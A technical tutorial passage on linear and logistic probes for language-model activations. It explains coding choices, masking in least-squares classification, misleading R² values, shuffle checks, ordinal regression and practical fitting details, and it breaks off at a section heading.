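# Linear and logistic probes for categorical information in language-model representations

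## What a probe is and what it is asked to predict

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to predict some property of the text, such as the part of speech of a word, the language of a passage, or the distance from the start of the line. If the probe predicts that property well on text it was not trained on, the activations contain information about it in a form the probe can extract. The method takes little compute because the language model runs only once over the labelled text, and the remaining work is ordinary statistics.

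A method that suits a category, such as part of speech, can mislead when applied to a count, such as distance along a line, and vice versa. Much of the trouble with probing for categories starts with linear regression, which many people try first even though it predicts quantities.

### From text to activations

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next piece of text from the text so far. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that nearly all current ones share a design called the transformer. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list. For example, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, receives "tokenizer" as two tokens, "token" and "izer". The integers are only labels and don't encode how many letters a token has.

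The network looks up a learned vector for each integer. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector for the token's place in the sequence. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) gives the sum as z_i = WE(x_i) + PE(i), where WE is the word embedding and PE is the position encoding. This sum enters a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or the token's representation. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 activations, each with 768 numbers. The network computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's vector after the last layer.

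### Training a probe

The word "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits with introducing linear probes. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers, not language models. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since a probe measures the network without changing it.

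The procedure has hardly changed since. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course text on interpretability, gives four steps: save the activations for labelled text, freeze the language model, fit a classifier to the labels, and test it on held-out data. Freezing the language model means that fitting the classifier doesn't change the model's weights.

For example, in an experiment in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), each prompt lists twenty objects in twenty lettered boxes. The probe predicts an entry's place in the list from the activation at the box letter, which is a vector of 1,280 numbers. The label is one of twenty classes, so random guessing would score 5%. The experimenters fit the probe on 20,000 activations from 1,000 prompts, test it on 1,000 different prompts, and repeat the process eight times with newly drawn prompts.

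Probes need separate test prompts because a linear probe with 768 weights can fit almost any labelling of 768 examples exactly, even a random one. High accuracy on the training examples may therefore reflect only the number of weights. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda also built his training and validation prompts from separate sets of words, so that the probe could not succeed by memorising the vocabulary. Some researchers do not use separate test prompts. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports how well its probes fit the prompts they were trained on, and states that it makes no claim about held-out data. Such results describe only the sampled activations and are weaker evidence.

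A probe measures how accessible information is to a simple classifier. Alain and Bengio point out that a later layer of an image network cannot hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a simple classifier could use. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file, which are at least as informative but would not help a person facing the lion.

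### One name for two procedures

"Linear probe" is an ambiguous term. Two different procedures go by it, and both multiply the activation h by a table of weights W and add a constant b:

- Least-squares probe: ŷ = Wh + b, where fitting minimises the squared distance between ŷ and the label.
- Logistic probe: p = softmax(Wh + b), where fitting minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability of the correct class falls.

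Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest score always gets the highest probability. The two probes therefore both choose a class by comparing linear scores, but differ in how their weights are fitted.

Authors rarely say whether by "linear probe" they mean logistic regression or least squares. Alain and Bengio used logistic regression, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines linear probes as classifiers. But in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the linear probe for word forms is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Two papers can report "linear probe accuracy" on the same property for probes trained with different losses, so it is worth checking the methods sections before comparing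 results.

The other difference is how the labels are coded. Integer coding might number nouns 1, verbs 2 and adjectives 3, and the probe predicts that number. One-hot coding gives each class its own column, so a noun is (1, 0, 0), a verb (0, 1, 0) and an adjective (0, 0, 1). The probe predicts all three values and chooses the class with the largest. Integer coding places verbs halfway between nouns and adjectives, so predicting adjective for a noun gives four times the squared error of predicting verb. This order and spacing have no basis in grammar, and renumbering the classes would give a different probe. One-hot coding puts every pair of classes the same distance apart, although least squares can still fail to predict a class whose representations lie between those of other classes.

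Logistic regression software usually accepts classes numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it uses the numbers only to identify the classes. A logistic probe's loss depends only on the probability it assigns to the correct class, so the numerical values of the labels don't affect it.

### Position as a number and as a set of classes

A probe's target can be numeric, categorical or ordinal. A numeric target, such as temperature, has meaningful distances between its values. A categorical target, such as part of speech, has separate values with no meaningful distances between them. An ordinal target, such as position in a text, has separate values in a definite order.

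Position can be counted in tokens, words or characters. In a line that begins "tokenizer help", the word "help" is the third token and the second word, and it ends 14 characters after the line break. All three counts rise along the line, so they are easy to confuse. To test whether GPT-2 Small tracks word index separately from token index, Nanda trained a logistic probe with seven classes, one per word index, on random words of one to three tokens each. At a fixed token index, the probe's predictions still leaned clearly towards the correct word index. However, he had not balanced token index across the classes, and he says the probe was probably using it in part.

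Researchers have treated each of these positions as a number, as a set of classes, or both. For the index of a token, Wang and Chen fitted linear regression to the learned position vectors of several models. Over 512 positions, the predictions were off by an average of about 1 position for GPT-2 and 34 for BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, treated token index as 1,024 classes and used a small neural network as the probe. For the index of a word, Baldwin and Newkirk, in *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, began with ten classes, then grouped the indices into bins because real sentences in their data could run past 100 words. They suggested regression as a follow-up because the model might represent word position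 as a quantity.

Predicting position as a single number with a linear probe assumes that position increases in equal steps along some direction in activation space. Predicting it as classes gives each position its own weight vector and assumes nothing about order or spacing. The choice of target is therefore a hypothesis about the representation, and a poor score may mean only that this hypothesis was wrong.

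*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) uses two probes to predict the digits of answers to arithmetic problems. One treats each digit as one of ten classes, and the other treats it as a point on a circle, where 9 is next to 0. In one group of models, the circular probe failed to recover the digits even though the models did the sums well. The paper's explanation is that those models do not represent digits in a circular format, which seems more plausible than that they produce correct digits without representing them internally.

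Regression and classification sometimes both work for the same quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. Linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break almost perfectly. Logistic regression with 150 classes, one for each count, also worked, with a typical error of about 5 characters.

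### Scoring the predictions

Four measures cover most of the literature.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the targets from their mean | Targets 1, 2, 3 and predictions 1.1, 2.0, 2.9 give 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99 |
| Accuracy | Share of examples for which the top-scoring class is correct | 15 correct out of 20 gives 75% |
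| AUC (area under the curve) | Share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive example has the higher score | Positives at 0.9 and 0.4, negatives at 0.6 and 0.1, give 3 pairs out of 4, or 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy | Average of −ln(probability of the correct class) | A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22; a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30 |

R² suits a numeric target, and AUC suits a choice between two classes. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* uses AUC for telling pain from pleasure and R² for predicting the intensity of either. Cross-entropy is mostly used as a loss to minimise when fitting a probe. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a two-class probe with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights.

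A probe can have a high R² and still make errors large enough to matter. The regression on character counts reached an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would still be about 5 characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits on the line.

Accuracy depends heavily on how finely the experimenter divides the target into classes. Baldwin and Newkirk's probe on GPT-2 Small scored 63% with ten bins of word position and 79% with five on the same texts, because fewer bins made the task easier. Accuracy also ignores distance, so with 1,024 token positions, guessing 500 when the true position is 501 counts as just as wrong as guessing 3. Haviv and colleagues avoided this problem by training on classes but reporting the average distance between the predicted and true positions, a sensible compromise for any ordinal target.

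### Decodable, encoded, used

A high score on held-out text may seem to support any of three claims. The first is that the property is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations. The second, which is stronger, is that the model encodes the property in the form the probe assumes, for example as steps along a line. The third is that the model uses the property, so that changing it in the activations would change the output.

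The current debate over these claims runs under the name "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They argue that asking whether the hypothesis is true in general leads nowhere, since the answer varies with the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Their replacement fixes all four and calls a feature linearly represented if some W and b keep the average loss at or below a stated tolerance ε:

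E[ℓ(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

If the loss ℓ is 0 for a correct class and 1 for a wrong one, the left side is 1 minus accuracy. A claim of this kind is meant to be falsifiable, and whether it holds can depend on small changes in the feature. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes scored 62–75% when predicting whether a disc was black or white, but 99% when predicting whether it was "mine or yours".

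A good probe score need not reflect anything the model has learned. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe can recover token position even from a randomly initialised transformer fed random vectors. Control tasks address the related worry that the probe has memorised its answers, by giving it arbitrary labels to learn.

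A claim about the form of a representation requires evidence about the shape of the activations themselves. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count and found that the 150 averages trace a twisting curve, most of it within six dimensions. A linear regression still predicts the count well, much as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase, but it does not capture the curve's twisting shape. Lee and colleagues list other shapes that researchers have reported, including circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers in addition problems.

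Decoding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds that linear probes can decode the carries in arithmetic problems, but notes that this does not make the decoded direction a causal variable. Nanda says the same of his word-index probe. To support the claim that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions of where to break the line shifted accordingly.

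## What goes wrong when linear regression is fitted to categories

When several examples share an activation but have different labels, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of those labels, and linear regression gets as close to such averages as a linear function can. This suits a count of characters but works poorly for categories, and what goes wrong depends on whether the experimenter uses integer or one-hot coding. The small worked examples below are original calculations on made-up data, which readers can check with a few lines of code.

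### Integer coding

Suppose a linear regression is fitted with nouns coded as 1, verbs as 2 and adjectives as 3. GPT-2 computes its activation at "cold" without access to the next word, so the activation is the same in "the cold water", where "cold" is an adjective, and "the cold was bitter", where it is a noun. If each use makes up half of the training examples, predicting either 1 or 3 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Predicting 2 always gives a squared error of 1. Least squares therefore predicts 2, the label for verbs, even though "cold" is never a verb in these examples. A logistic probe can give noun and adjective a probability of about 0.5 each.

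The same compromise would be sensible for word position. If a probe cannot tell the first word from the third, it can predict the second and be off by only one position. Integer coding assumes that the classes have an order and that neighbouring classes are equally far apart, and both assumptions are true for word positions.

When they are false, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one number x is enough to describe each activation, with nouns at x = 0, verbs at x = 1 and adjectives at x = 2. Under the coding above, the line 1 + x predicts every label exactly and R² is 1. If we keep the same activations but swap two codes, so that verbs are 3 and adjectives are 2, the best line becomes 1.5 + 0.5x. Its predictions are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and R² drops to 0.25. Every verb now gets a prediction of 2, which is the code for adjectives.

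Integer coding is harmless with two classes, because there is only one gap between the codes and swapping them just reverses the slope of the fitted line. It is also defensible for ordered categories with roughly equal gaps, such as mild, moderate and severe. For three or more unordered classes, there is usually no good way to choose the numbers.

### One-hot scores and the pull of easy points

One-hot coding removes the false order. Among examples with a given activation, the average of a class's column is the share that belong to the class, which is the probability of the class at that activation. The fitted scores therefore look like estimates of probabilities, and they sum to 1 across the classes if the regression includes a constant term.

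Linear regression can give scores below 0 or above 1, which cannot be probabilities. Suppose two examples of class 0 are at x = 0 and x = 1, and two of class 1 are at x = 2 and x = 3. We only need to fit the score for class 1, since the score for class 0 is 1 minus that. The least-squares line is −0.1 + 0.4x, which gives scores of −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. The first and last are out of range, even though the data has no noise and the line was fitted to these same examples. The scores still rank the examples correctly, so AUC is unaffected, but cross-entropy is undefined for a negative score because a negative number has no real logarithm.

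The classifications here are all correct, and the line crosses 0.5 at x = 1.5, halfway between the two classes. We now add one more example of class 1, at x = 20. It is on the correct side of the boundary and farther from it than any other point. But the line gives it a score of 7.9 when its label is 1, so its squared error is 47.6, compared with 0.2 for the other four points combined. Least squares flattens the line to about 0.425 + 0.034x, which reduces the total squared error from 47.8 to 0.88 but moves the boundary to x = 2.23. The example at x = 2 now scores 0.49, so the probe wrongly assigns it to class 0.

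An easily classified point has thus caused an error on a point near the boundary. *Linear Models for Classification*, a chapter of Bishop's 2006 textbook on pattern recognition, shows the same effect in two dimensions. Adding a group of points far from the boundary, all on the correct side, tilts the least-squares boundary but hardly moves the logistic one. The chapter describes squared error as penalising predictions that are "too correct".

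Cross-entropy has no such penalty. Suppose a logistic probe gives class 1 a score of 4(x − 1.5) and turns it into a probability. At x = 2 the loss is 0.13, and at x = 20 it is less than 10⁻³². Moving the boundary to accommodate the distant point would reduce that point's loss by practically nothing and raise the loss at x = 2.

In their machine learning course notes, Murray and Onken (2019) give an example where a quadratic can separate two classes perfectly but least squares fails to find it. They draw 200 values of x between 0 and 10, label those between 1 and 3 as class 1 and the rest as class 0, and fit a quadratic by least squares. For comparison, they plot a quadratic chosen by hand, −1 + 2x − 0.5x², which exceeds 0.5 exactly when x is between 1 and 3 and so classifies every point correctly. But at x = 10 its value is −31 and the label is 0, which gives a squared error of 961.

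Least squares penalizes errors of that size heavily. With a very large sample, its quadratic tends to 0.62 − 0.108x + 0.0036x², which exceeds 0.5 only for x below about 1.16. It therefore labels nearly all of class 1 as class 0, and everything between 0 and 1 as class 1. Its accuracy is about 72%, worse than the 80% from always answering class 0. The quadratic has the lower squared error, but squared error is a poor guide to classification.

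Least squares gives the maximum-likelihood fit if labels follow a Gaussian distribution around the prediction. Labels that can only be 0 or 1 do not, and *Linear Models for Classification* gives this mismatch as the reason the method's failure is unsurprising.

### Masking

With three or more classes, one-hot least squares can do much worse. It may never predict a class that lies between others, even when the classes are cleanly separated, a problem statisticians call masking.

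The smallest example has three classes of equal size at x = −1, 0 and 1. The labels for the left class are 1, 0 and 0. They average 1/3 and fall as x rises, and the best-fitting line is 1/3 − x/2. By symmetry, the line for the right class is 1/3 + x/2. The labels for the middle class are 0, 1 and 0. A straight line cannot be low at both ends and high in the middle, so the best fit is flat at 1/3.

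| x | Least-squares scores (left, middle, right) | Choice | Softmax scores (left, middle, right) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83, 0.33, −0.17 | left | 0.5, 0, −1.5 | left |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | tie | −0.5, 0, −0.5 | middle |
| 0.2 | 0.23, 0.33, 0.43 | right | −0.7, 0, −0.3 | middle |
| 1 | −0.17, 0.33, 0.83 | right | −1.5, 0, 0.5 | right |

The middle class ties for the highest score at exactly x = 0, and another class scores higher everywhere else. If the middle class's members were spread a little to either side of 0, the probe would assign some to the left class and the others to the right.

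The softmax scores in the table come from the formula kx − k²/2, with k = −1, 0 and 1 for the three classes. The class whose k is nearest to x gets the highest score. This is because the squared distance from x to k is x² − 2kx + k², and halving that and changing its sign gives kx − k²/2 − x²/2. The last term is the same for every class, so dropping it doesn't change which class scores highest, and the remaining expression is linear in x. A linear probe can therefore represent the correct answer, but minimizing squared error produces a different fit. At x = −1, for instance, the formula gives the class k = 1 a score of −1.5. Its label is 0, so this adds 2.25 to the squared error, even though such a low score for an absent class doesn't make the classification wrong.

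Masking also depends on how many examples each class has. If the middle class has twice as many examples as each of the others, the fitted scores become 1/4 − x/2, 1/2 and 1/4 + x/2, and the middle class has the highest score everywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Balancing the classes, as experimenters usually try to do, therefore doesn't prevent masking, and the same probe can mask a class on one dataset but not on another just because the class proportions differ.

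More classes in a row make things worse. For ten equally common positions at x = 1 to 10, the least-squares score of class k is

1/10 + (x − 5.5)(k − 5.5)/82.5

When x is above 5.5, the score for class k rises steadily with k, so class 10 always scores highest, while class 1 always scores highest when x is below 5.5. At position 7, for example, class 7 scores 0.127 and class 10 scores 0.182. The probe therefore predicts only classes 1 and 10, and its accuracy is 20%. With 150 positions, its accuracy would be 1.3%.

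Adding polynomial terms to the regression helps. In a simulation with three slightly overlapping classes along a line, an x² term cut the error rate from 33% to 4%, close to the lowest achievable rate of 2.5%. But K classes along a line may need powers up to K − 1, and with many input dimensions they may also need products of different inputs. For a GPT-2 activation of 768 numbers, the squares and pairwise products alone add 295,296 inputs, which would reliably handle only three classes along a line.

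Classes in real data rarely fall in a perfect line, but partial masking is fairly common. Breheny warns in the lecture slides *Classification* that complete or partial masking can easily occur when there are many classes. A standard vowel-recognition dataset has 11 classes and ten measurements per sound, and three directions account for 90% of the variation. One-hot least squares misclassifies 67% of the test examples. Linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, misclassifies 56%, and logistic regression misclassifies 51%. All three methods compare linear scores. The dataset is hard for every method, and masking is probably why least squares does worst, though the error rates alone do not prove it.

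This problem can still occur in language models, even though their activations have hundreds of dimensions. It depends on how many of those dimensions the class means occupy, where a class mean is the average activation over all examples of a class. If 50 class means lie near a plane in a 768-dimensional space, the other 766 dimensions do little to help least squares separate the classes.

### Three layouts of the same ten positions

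The effect of layout is easiest to see without noise. Suppose a model represents ten equally common positions, each with a single exact activation. The activations could be evenly spaced along a straight line or around a circle, or each position could have its own direction, at right angles to all the others and equally far from each of them. The table gives the results for each layout, again by direct calculation. The logistic probe has no penalty on its weights.

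| Layout | Integer regression, R² | One-hot regression, accuracy | Logistic probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Circle | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten independent directions | 1 | 100% | 100% |

On the line, one-hot regression gets eight out of ten positions wrong, while the other regression gets them all right with the same activations and the same squared error. An experimenter who tried only one-hot regression might conclude that the layer held almost no information about position, even though it encoded position exactly along a line.

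One-hot regression does pick the correct class when the classes lie on a circle. The score for each class is 1/10 plus 1/5 of the cosine of the angle between the activation and that class. The correct class scores 0.30 and its neighbours score 0.26, so a little noise would cause errors.

Integer regression has trouble on the circle because positions 1 and 10 are neighbours there while their codes are nine apart. Its R² of 0.63 sounds respectable. The predictions are poor all the same. Positions 1 and 5 both get 4.5, and positions 6 and 10 both get 6.5. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong answer for eight positions and an exact tie for the other two. For K positions on a circle the general formula is

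R² = 6 / ((K² − 1) sin²(π/K))

As K grows, this tends to 6/π², or about 0.61. A perfect circle would therefore produce a moderate R² of around 0.6, so an experimenter who sees such a value should plot the class means before concluding that the representation is noisy.

Only the logistic probe reaches 100% in every row, because linear scores can separate each position from the others in all of these layouts. Its accuracy therefore does not show which layout the model has.

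### Why a high R² does not show a number line

In the last row of the table, regression on the numbers 1 to 10 fits perfectly even though the ten independent directions have no order. The activation for position 1 is 1 on the first axis and 0 on the rest, the activation for position 2 is 1 on the second axis and 0 on the rest, and so on. A probe with weights 1 to 10 on the corresponding axes therefore outputs the correct number for each position.

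Any other numbering would fit equally well. If the experimenter assigned the ten positions the codes 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 10, 3, 8, 6 and 5, the probe would use those as its weights and R² would still be 1. The order comes from the labels, which the regression copies into the weights. R² can therefore be perfect whether the model represents the positions along a straight number line or as ten unrelated vectors.

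Shuffling the codes tells the two apart. The check has four steps.

1. Fit the regression with the true numbering and record R².
2. Randomly reassign the codes among the classes, giving every example of a class the same new code.
3. Refit the regression and record R² again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and compare the true R² with the results.

A simple formula gives the average to expect. Let K be the number of classes, all equally common, and let r be the number of dimensions that the class means span around their overall average. For a regression on the class means, the expected R² over all shuffles is

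r / (K − 1)

Once their average is subtracted, K codes can vary in K − 1 independent ways. A random shuffle spreads the variation evenly across these on average. The regression can reproduce r of them, so on average it explains r/(K − 1) of the variation.

In the earlier example with nouns, verbs and adjectives on a line, r is 1 and K is 3, so the average R² should be 0.5. Two of the six possible numberings follow the order along the line, in one direction or the other, and give an R² of 1. The other four give 0.25, so the average over all six is 0.5.

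For ten positions on a line, the true R² is 1 and the shuffled average is 1/9, or 0.11. For ten positions on a circle, the true R² is 0.63 and the shuffled average is 0.22. With ten independent directions, r is 9 rather than 10, because the ten deviations from their average sum to zero and so span only nine dimensions. Both figures are then 1, and the regression gives no evidence about order. The check needs more than one shuffle, because roughly one in twenty shuffles of ten positions on a line gives an R² above 0.4 by chance.

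The check is most needed when there are few classes and many dimensions, as is common in probing. Nanda's probe for word index took activations from GPT-2 Small after layer 3 and chose among seven word positions. Seven class means in 768 dimensions almost always span six dimensions, the most they can, so regression on the class means could fit any numbering of the words. A high R² would have been little evidence of a number line, and treating the index as a category was the safer choice. The problem can persist with more classes. With 1,024 unrelated position vectors in 768 dimensions, the expected R² after shuffling is still 0.75. For the 150 character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the averages lie mostly in six dimensions. Ignoring the other dimensions, the formula gives about 0.04, far below the reported 0.985.

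Activations vary within each class, which lowers R² for both the true and the shuffled numbering. This variation may also hide very small differences between class means, so in practice r is the number of dimensions in which the classes differ by more than the noise. Running the shuffles on held-out text is safer than relying on the formula.

Another check is to withhold all examples of a position from training and test whether the probe can predict it. If the positions lie on a straight line, the probe predicts the withheld position exactly, because the other positions determine where it falls. If each position has its own independent direction, the training data contain no examples along the withheld position's direction. A probe with the smallest weights that fit the training data, which is what standard software produces, then predicts the average of the other nine codes, which is 6 for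 position 1 and 5 for position 10.

Both checks show whether the activations contain order. A steadily rising curve would pass the shuffle test as easily as a straight line, so researchers still need to look at the class means after running either check.

### Ordinal regression

Positions are equally spaced in the text, but a model's activations for them may not be. Integer regression assumes equal steps in the activations, while one-hot regression ignores the order. *Linear-Time Modeling of Linguistic Structure* (2023) notes that these are the two usual treatments of ordered classes. Statisticians also use ordinal regression, a group of methods designed for classes that are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced.

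The standard version, ordered logit, combines one direction w with a rising series of thresholds θ. For an activation h,

P(class ≤ k) = σ(θₖ − w·h)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of a single class is the difference between two neighbouring values. With three classes, thresholds at −1 and 1, and w·h = 0, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. The middle class wins, so masking does not arise. The thresholds can also sit at any distances from one another, so the method does not assume that the classes are equally spaced in the activations. For ten positions and 768-number activations it needs 777 fitted values, against 7,690 for a logistic probe, which helps when labelled examples are scarce.

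Ordered logit keeps one weakness of integer coding. If an activation is equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 3, the method still tends to give class 2 a large share of the probability. It also uses a single direction, so it cannot recover positions around a circle.

A looser method replaces the single choice with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the class is above 1, above 2, and so on. *Modeling Compositionality with Multiplicative Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) uses this coding, from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, for fine-grained sentiment labels. For a phrase in class 3, the first two answers are yes and the rest are no. The network computes a separate probability for each question with σ. The decoder then counts the yes answers from the start and stops at the first no, so even a contradictory output such as yes, no, yes gives a single class.

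This coding also works on the circle, because each question has its own weights. A straight line can separate positions 1 to 4 from positions 5 to 10, and other straight lines can split the positions at every other threshold. The coding needs about as many weights as a logistic probe.

Experimenters can also use an ordinary classifier and account for the order of the categories when they score it, as Haviv and colleagues did for token position. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trains linear readouts on the frozen activations of language models that take images as well as text, to predict ordered labels. It scores them by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the examples in the correct order and ignores the distances between them. With a prompt that stated the scale and the answer format, all 12 combinations of model and dataset scored at least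 0.756. The highest score was 0.938, for Qwen3-VL on Adience, a collection of face photographs labelled by age group.

On the dataset where a neutral prompt did worst, a better prompt raised correlations from between 0.255 and 0.365 to about 0.757. The paper concludes that the models' mistakes on such tasks cannot come from a lack of internal evidence, which is reasonable for activations collected under the better prompt. The correlations do not show whether that evidence lies along a line, because categories with independent directions would also allow perfect scores from integer regression, an ordinal probe or a rank correlation.

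## Fitting a logistic probe, and when least squares will do

Software fits a logistic probe by starting from a guess, usually all zeros, and improving the weights in small steps, because no formula gives the best weights. The size of each step depends on how wrong the current prediction is, so an easily classified point hardly affects the fit.

### The gradient

For an activation h, the probe computes a score for each class k, s_k = w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is that class's row in the table of weights. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

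p_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j)

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p for the correct class. Its gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each weight, is the predicted probability minus the label, times the activation:

∂loss/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights.

With three classes, an activation h = (1, 2), weights of zero and the constants b ignored, each class has a probability of 1/3. If the first class is correct, the gradient is −2/3 times (1, 2) for its weights and 1/3 times (1, 2) for those of each other class. Subtracting 0.3 times the gradient gives the first class weights of (0.2, 0.4) and the other two (−0.1, −0.2). The probability of the correct class rises from 0.33 to 0.69, so the next step from this example is less than half as large.

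Half the squared error has a gradient of the same form, (ŷ_k − y_k) h, but ŷ_k is a raw score instead of a probability, so its difference from the label is no longer limited to 1. In the earlier example with an easy point at x = 20, the least-squares line −0.1 + 0.4x gave that point a score of 7.9 for a label of 1. The gradient for the slope has magnitude 6.9 × 20 = 138 at that point, compared with 0.6 at x = 2, near the boundary. For a logistic probe with a score of 4(x − 1.5), the magnitudes are about 10⁻³¹ at x = 20 and 0.24 at x = 2.

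The fitted weights have a simple reading in terms of odds:

ln(p_j / p_k) = (w_j − w_k)·h + b_j − b_k

Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no probability, so the weights for "noun" mean little on their own. The difference between the noun and verb weights determines how a change in the activation affects the odds of noun against verb. If the change raises the noun score by 0.69 relative to the verb score, those odds double.

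### From activations to a reported score

Before fitting a probe, the experimenter has to split the data into training and test sets, and splitting tokens at random is often wrong. If the target is a document's topic and 200 documents supply 100 tokens each, there are 20,000 activations but only 200 independent labels, few enough for a probe with 768 weights to memorise. If every document has tokens in both sets, the probe can score well by recognising documents, even when topics are assigned to them at random. Putting all of a document's tokens in the same set prevents this.

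For a property of words, the training and test sets should share no words, as in Nanda's word-index experiment. *Model Internal Sleuthing* describes its splits as stratified, with similar class proportions in each, but does not mention keeping the words in each set distinct, so the same words may well appear in both. When the target is the word's dictionary form, every class has to appear in training, but the experimenter can still train on "walk" and "walks" and test on "walked".

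The next step is to standardise the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set. This matters because of the penalty on large weights. To have the same effect on the scores as a dimension with a standard deviation of 1, a dimension with a standard deviation of 1,000 needs a weight only a thousandth as large, so its squared weight adds only a millionth as much to the penalty.

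Differences of this size do occur. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of each of ten models. These huge values occur in a few dimensions and often at a few tokens, especially the first. Leaving out the first position cut that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%.

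The first token can also distort the standardising. If one token in 500 has a value of 8,000 in some dimension, and the rest vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 357. Dividing by it leaves the ordinary tokens with a standard deviation of only about 0.003. Dropping the first token before computing the standard deviations is therefore safer, unless the probe needs it.

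Most of the information in a representation can lie outside the directions with the most variance. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions account for 90% of the variance, yet a least-squares probe predicts a word's inflection (its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense) with 96% accuracy. Experimenters sometimes compress activations to the few directions with the most variance before probing, which in such a model could discard nearly everything the probe needs.

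Rare classes may need extra weight in training. The blog post *Try training token-level probes* describes a logistic probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B that marks the exact tokens that make an answer false, such as "London" in a sentence naming the capital of France. Nearly all tokens are neutral, so the author reweighted the training examples. A common scheme weights each example by n/(K n_k), where n is the number of examples, K the number of classes and n_k the number of examples in that example's class. With 990 neutral tokens and 10 false ones, the weights are about 0.5 and 50, so each class contributes the same total weight.

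Weighting changes what the probabilities mean. In this example it multiplies the odds of "false" by 99, so a weighted probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to a real probability of about 0.08 (odds of 1 to 11). The weighted scores are fine for ranking tokens, but they overstate the chance that a token is false.

The penalty strength λ should be chosen by cross-validation. The experimenter divides the training documents into, say, five groups. For each candidate λ, they fit the probe on four groups and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been held out once. They then refit the probe on all the training data using the λ with the best average score, and use the test set only after that. The token-level post instead chose the penalty on the test set, which it acknowledges. It reports that the effect is probably small, because test scores did not fluctuate much.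 But for two of the probes, trained on whole answers, the pattern of scores across tokens depended quite a bit on the penalty.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. In the English corpus behind *Model Internal Sleuthing*, 49.5% of the words are nouns, 31.2% are verbs and 19.4% are adjectives, so a probe that always answered "noun" would score about 50% on part of speech. A confusion matrix, which counts the predictions for each true class, shows which classes the probe confuses. The matrix below uses invented counts, with classes in roughly the same proportions as the corpus.

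| True class | Predicted noun | Predicted verb | Predicted adjective | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun (500) | 480 | 15 | 5 | 96% |
| Verb (300) | 30 | 265 | 5 | 88% |
| Adjective (200) | 110 | 10 | 80 | 40% |

The overall accuracy of 82.5% doesn't show that the probe labels most adjectives as nouns. A masked class is also easy to spot in such a table, because the column for its predictions is nearly empty.

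### Complete separation

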